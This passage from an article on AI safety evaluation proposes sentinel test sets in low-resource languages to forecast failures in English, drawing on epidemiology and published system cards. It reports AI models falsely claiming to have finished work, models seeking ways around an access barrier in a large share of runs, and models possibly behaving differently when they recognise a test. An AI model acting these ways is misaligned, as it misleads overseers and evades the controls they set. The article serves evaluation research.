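| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One sparse domain gets worse, and so does comprehension there | Capability failure | Repair the domain; make no forecast for English |
| One sparse domain gets worse, but comprehension does not | Local gap | Repair the domain; check closely related ones |
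| Several unrelated sparse domains get worse, but their twins do not | Erosion or a hidden shared cause | Record a forecast; test English with many more prompts before release |
| Sparse domains and their twins get worse together | A general failure that is already present | Treat it as a current fault |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use of the model, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task.

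The forecast has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. For instance, a developer might record that the rate at which its model falsely claims to have finished work has risen from 10% to 20% in Burmese and in an old spreadsheet format. The developer could then forecast a 30% chance that the rate will exceed 1% in English office tasks within two releases. It should also record the probability it would have given from the English record alone, say 15%. The developer could measure the English failure rates by replaying conversations.

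The Brier score then measures which forecast was better:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure appears and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the failure appears, the 30% forecast scores 0.49 and the 15% forecast 0.72. If it does not, they score 0.09 and 0.02. If failures like this follow 30% of the time, then over many cases the 30% forecasts, which used the sentinel set, would average 0.21, and the 15% forecasts, which did not, would average about 0.23. With a difference that small, a handful of alarms could not show whether the set was worth consulting.

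The developer should make forecasts for quiet domains as well, so that the scores also count the failures that the set missed.

### What public health does with sentinels

Epidemiologists have used sentinels for decades. Some health agencies keep flocks of chickens outdoors and regularly test their blood for antibodies to mosquito-borne viruses such as West Nile virus. The chickens do not infect people, but infections in the flock can warn of human cases because agencies know that mosquitoes spread the virus to both. Researchers have not yet established a similar causal link between a model's failures in Burmese and its failures in English.

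In many countries, a chosen group of doctors reports each week how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms. Health agencies get prompt and detailed figures from a few clinics instead of patchy ones from all of them. A sentinel test set similarly covers a few data-sparse domains in detail and leaves out thousands of others.

To check a warning system, epidemiologists compare its past alarms with later confirmed cases. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that a real outbreak followed. It depends partly on how common outbreaks are:

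positive predictive value = s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of periods that lead to an outbreak, s is the share of those periods that set off an alarm, and f is the share of all other periods that set one off. Suppose s is 80% and f is 5%. If b is 10%, an alarm is right 64% of the time. If b is 2%, an alarm is right only 25% of the time. Likewise, an alarm about a common fault, such as flattery, would deserve more confidence than an alarm with the same s and f about a very rare fault.

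An early signal also has to predict better than ordinary records. Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate flu levels in the United States before official figures came out. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and that three-week-old official figures were a better guide to current flu levels.

Epidemiologists can check their systems in many places and against a new flu season every year, while a developer may release only a few models a year. Running the sentinel set on stored older versions would provide more cases quickly. But the people who choose the domains and thresholds should not know which versions later went wrong, or they could pick domains and thresholds that happen to fit those results.

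### Keeping the signal

A sentinel set can stop being useful for monitoring if developers respond to its alarms by training on the same domains. Suppose a model fails a safety test in Khmer, and the developer adds Khmer safety examples until the score recovers. If the failure came from a weakness that also affects English, that weakness may still be there, but the Khmer test will no longer detect it. This is a realistic worry because the repairs in SeaLLM-v2 and Sarvam-M stayed mostly local.

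The remedy is to repair the domain but keep other domains and prompts away from the people who train the model. OpenAI does something similar with jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra came from an attacker model that the company had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also built some alignment tests only after training had finished. One of these tests presents a model with a barrier, such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. GPT-6 Astra cannot have trained on that test, although it may have trained on similar situations.

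Even secret prompts become less useful over time. They can leak into training data, and a developer who repeatedly picks the model version that scores best on them is selecting for performance on those particular prompts. Scores on replacement prompts can't be compared directly with earlier versions' scores, but running both sets on one release would show how the two sets of scores relate.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. A set of strange prompts in rare languages could be especially easy to recognise as a test. Developers can base prompts on real requests, with private details removed, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in the same domains after release.

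Models' ability to recognise tests might make a sparse domain more informative. If a model behaved well on an English test because it recognised it as a test, but didn't recognise the same test in Burmese, the Burmese result could be closer to its usual behaviour in both languages. This is speculation, and a real gap in Burmese safety training would produce the same results.

Automated judges are another source of error, and they do not always perform worst in rare languages. In the joint exercise, Vij and colleagues found that the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer.

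A developer can correct for a judge's errors after measuring them in each language. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, then

true failure rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a judge catches 70% of failures in Telugu and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. A model that fails 10% of the time will have a measured failure rate of 11.5%, and the formula corrects this to 10%. If the developer switches to a better judge that catches 95% of failures, the measured rate will rise to 14% even though the model has not changed. The developer should therefore use the new judge to rescore the old version's answers before comparing them with the new version's.

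### What developers do now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, has recommended parts of this design. Its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers multilingual tests of whether AI models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and the brief describes safety training outside English as rare.

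The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers test high-priority languages fully, test a second group more lightly, and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, however few people use it. The Forum also recommends protecting test sets, replacing prompts regularly, checking the judge separately in each language, and reporting results by language instead of as a single score. The tests are meant to find weaknesses in the languages tested, and the Forum does not propose using them to forecast failures in English.

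Published results are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of harmful and harmless requests on 16 subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. By the Common Crawl tiers that Aziz and colleagues used, four of these languages are high-resource, three are medium-resource and none is low-resource.

Anthropic's main tables combine all seven languages. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat product, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%. If every language had the same number of prompts, that difference could come from a fall of about 12 percentage points in Hindi alone or 1.7 points in each of the seven languages. A sentinel set is meant to distinguish those two cases.

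In the chat product, which adds safety instructions, the order was reversed, with 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Opus 5. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately. Here, a developer who tested only the product would have missed the decline in the underlying model.

Anthropic did break the decline down by subject, and traced most of it to requests about illegal substances. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model, too, responded harmlessly slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of the same kind of request. Readers can therefore see this weakness in two successive releases, and could follow a weakness in Hindi or Arabic the same way if Anthropic published the rates for each language.
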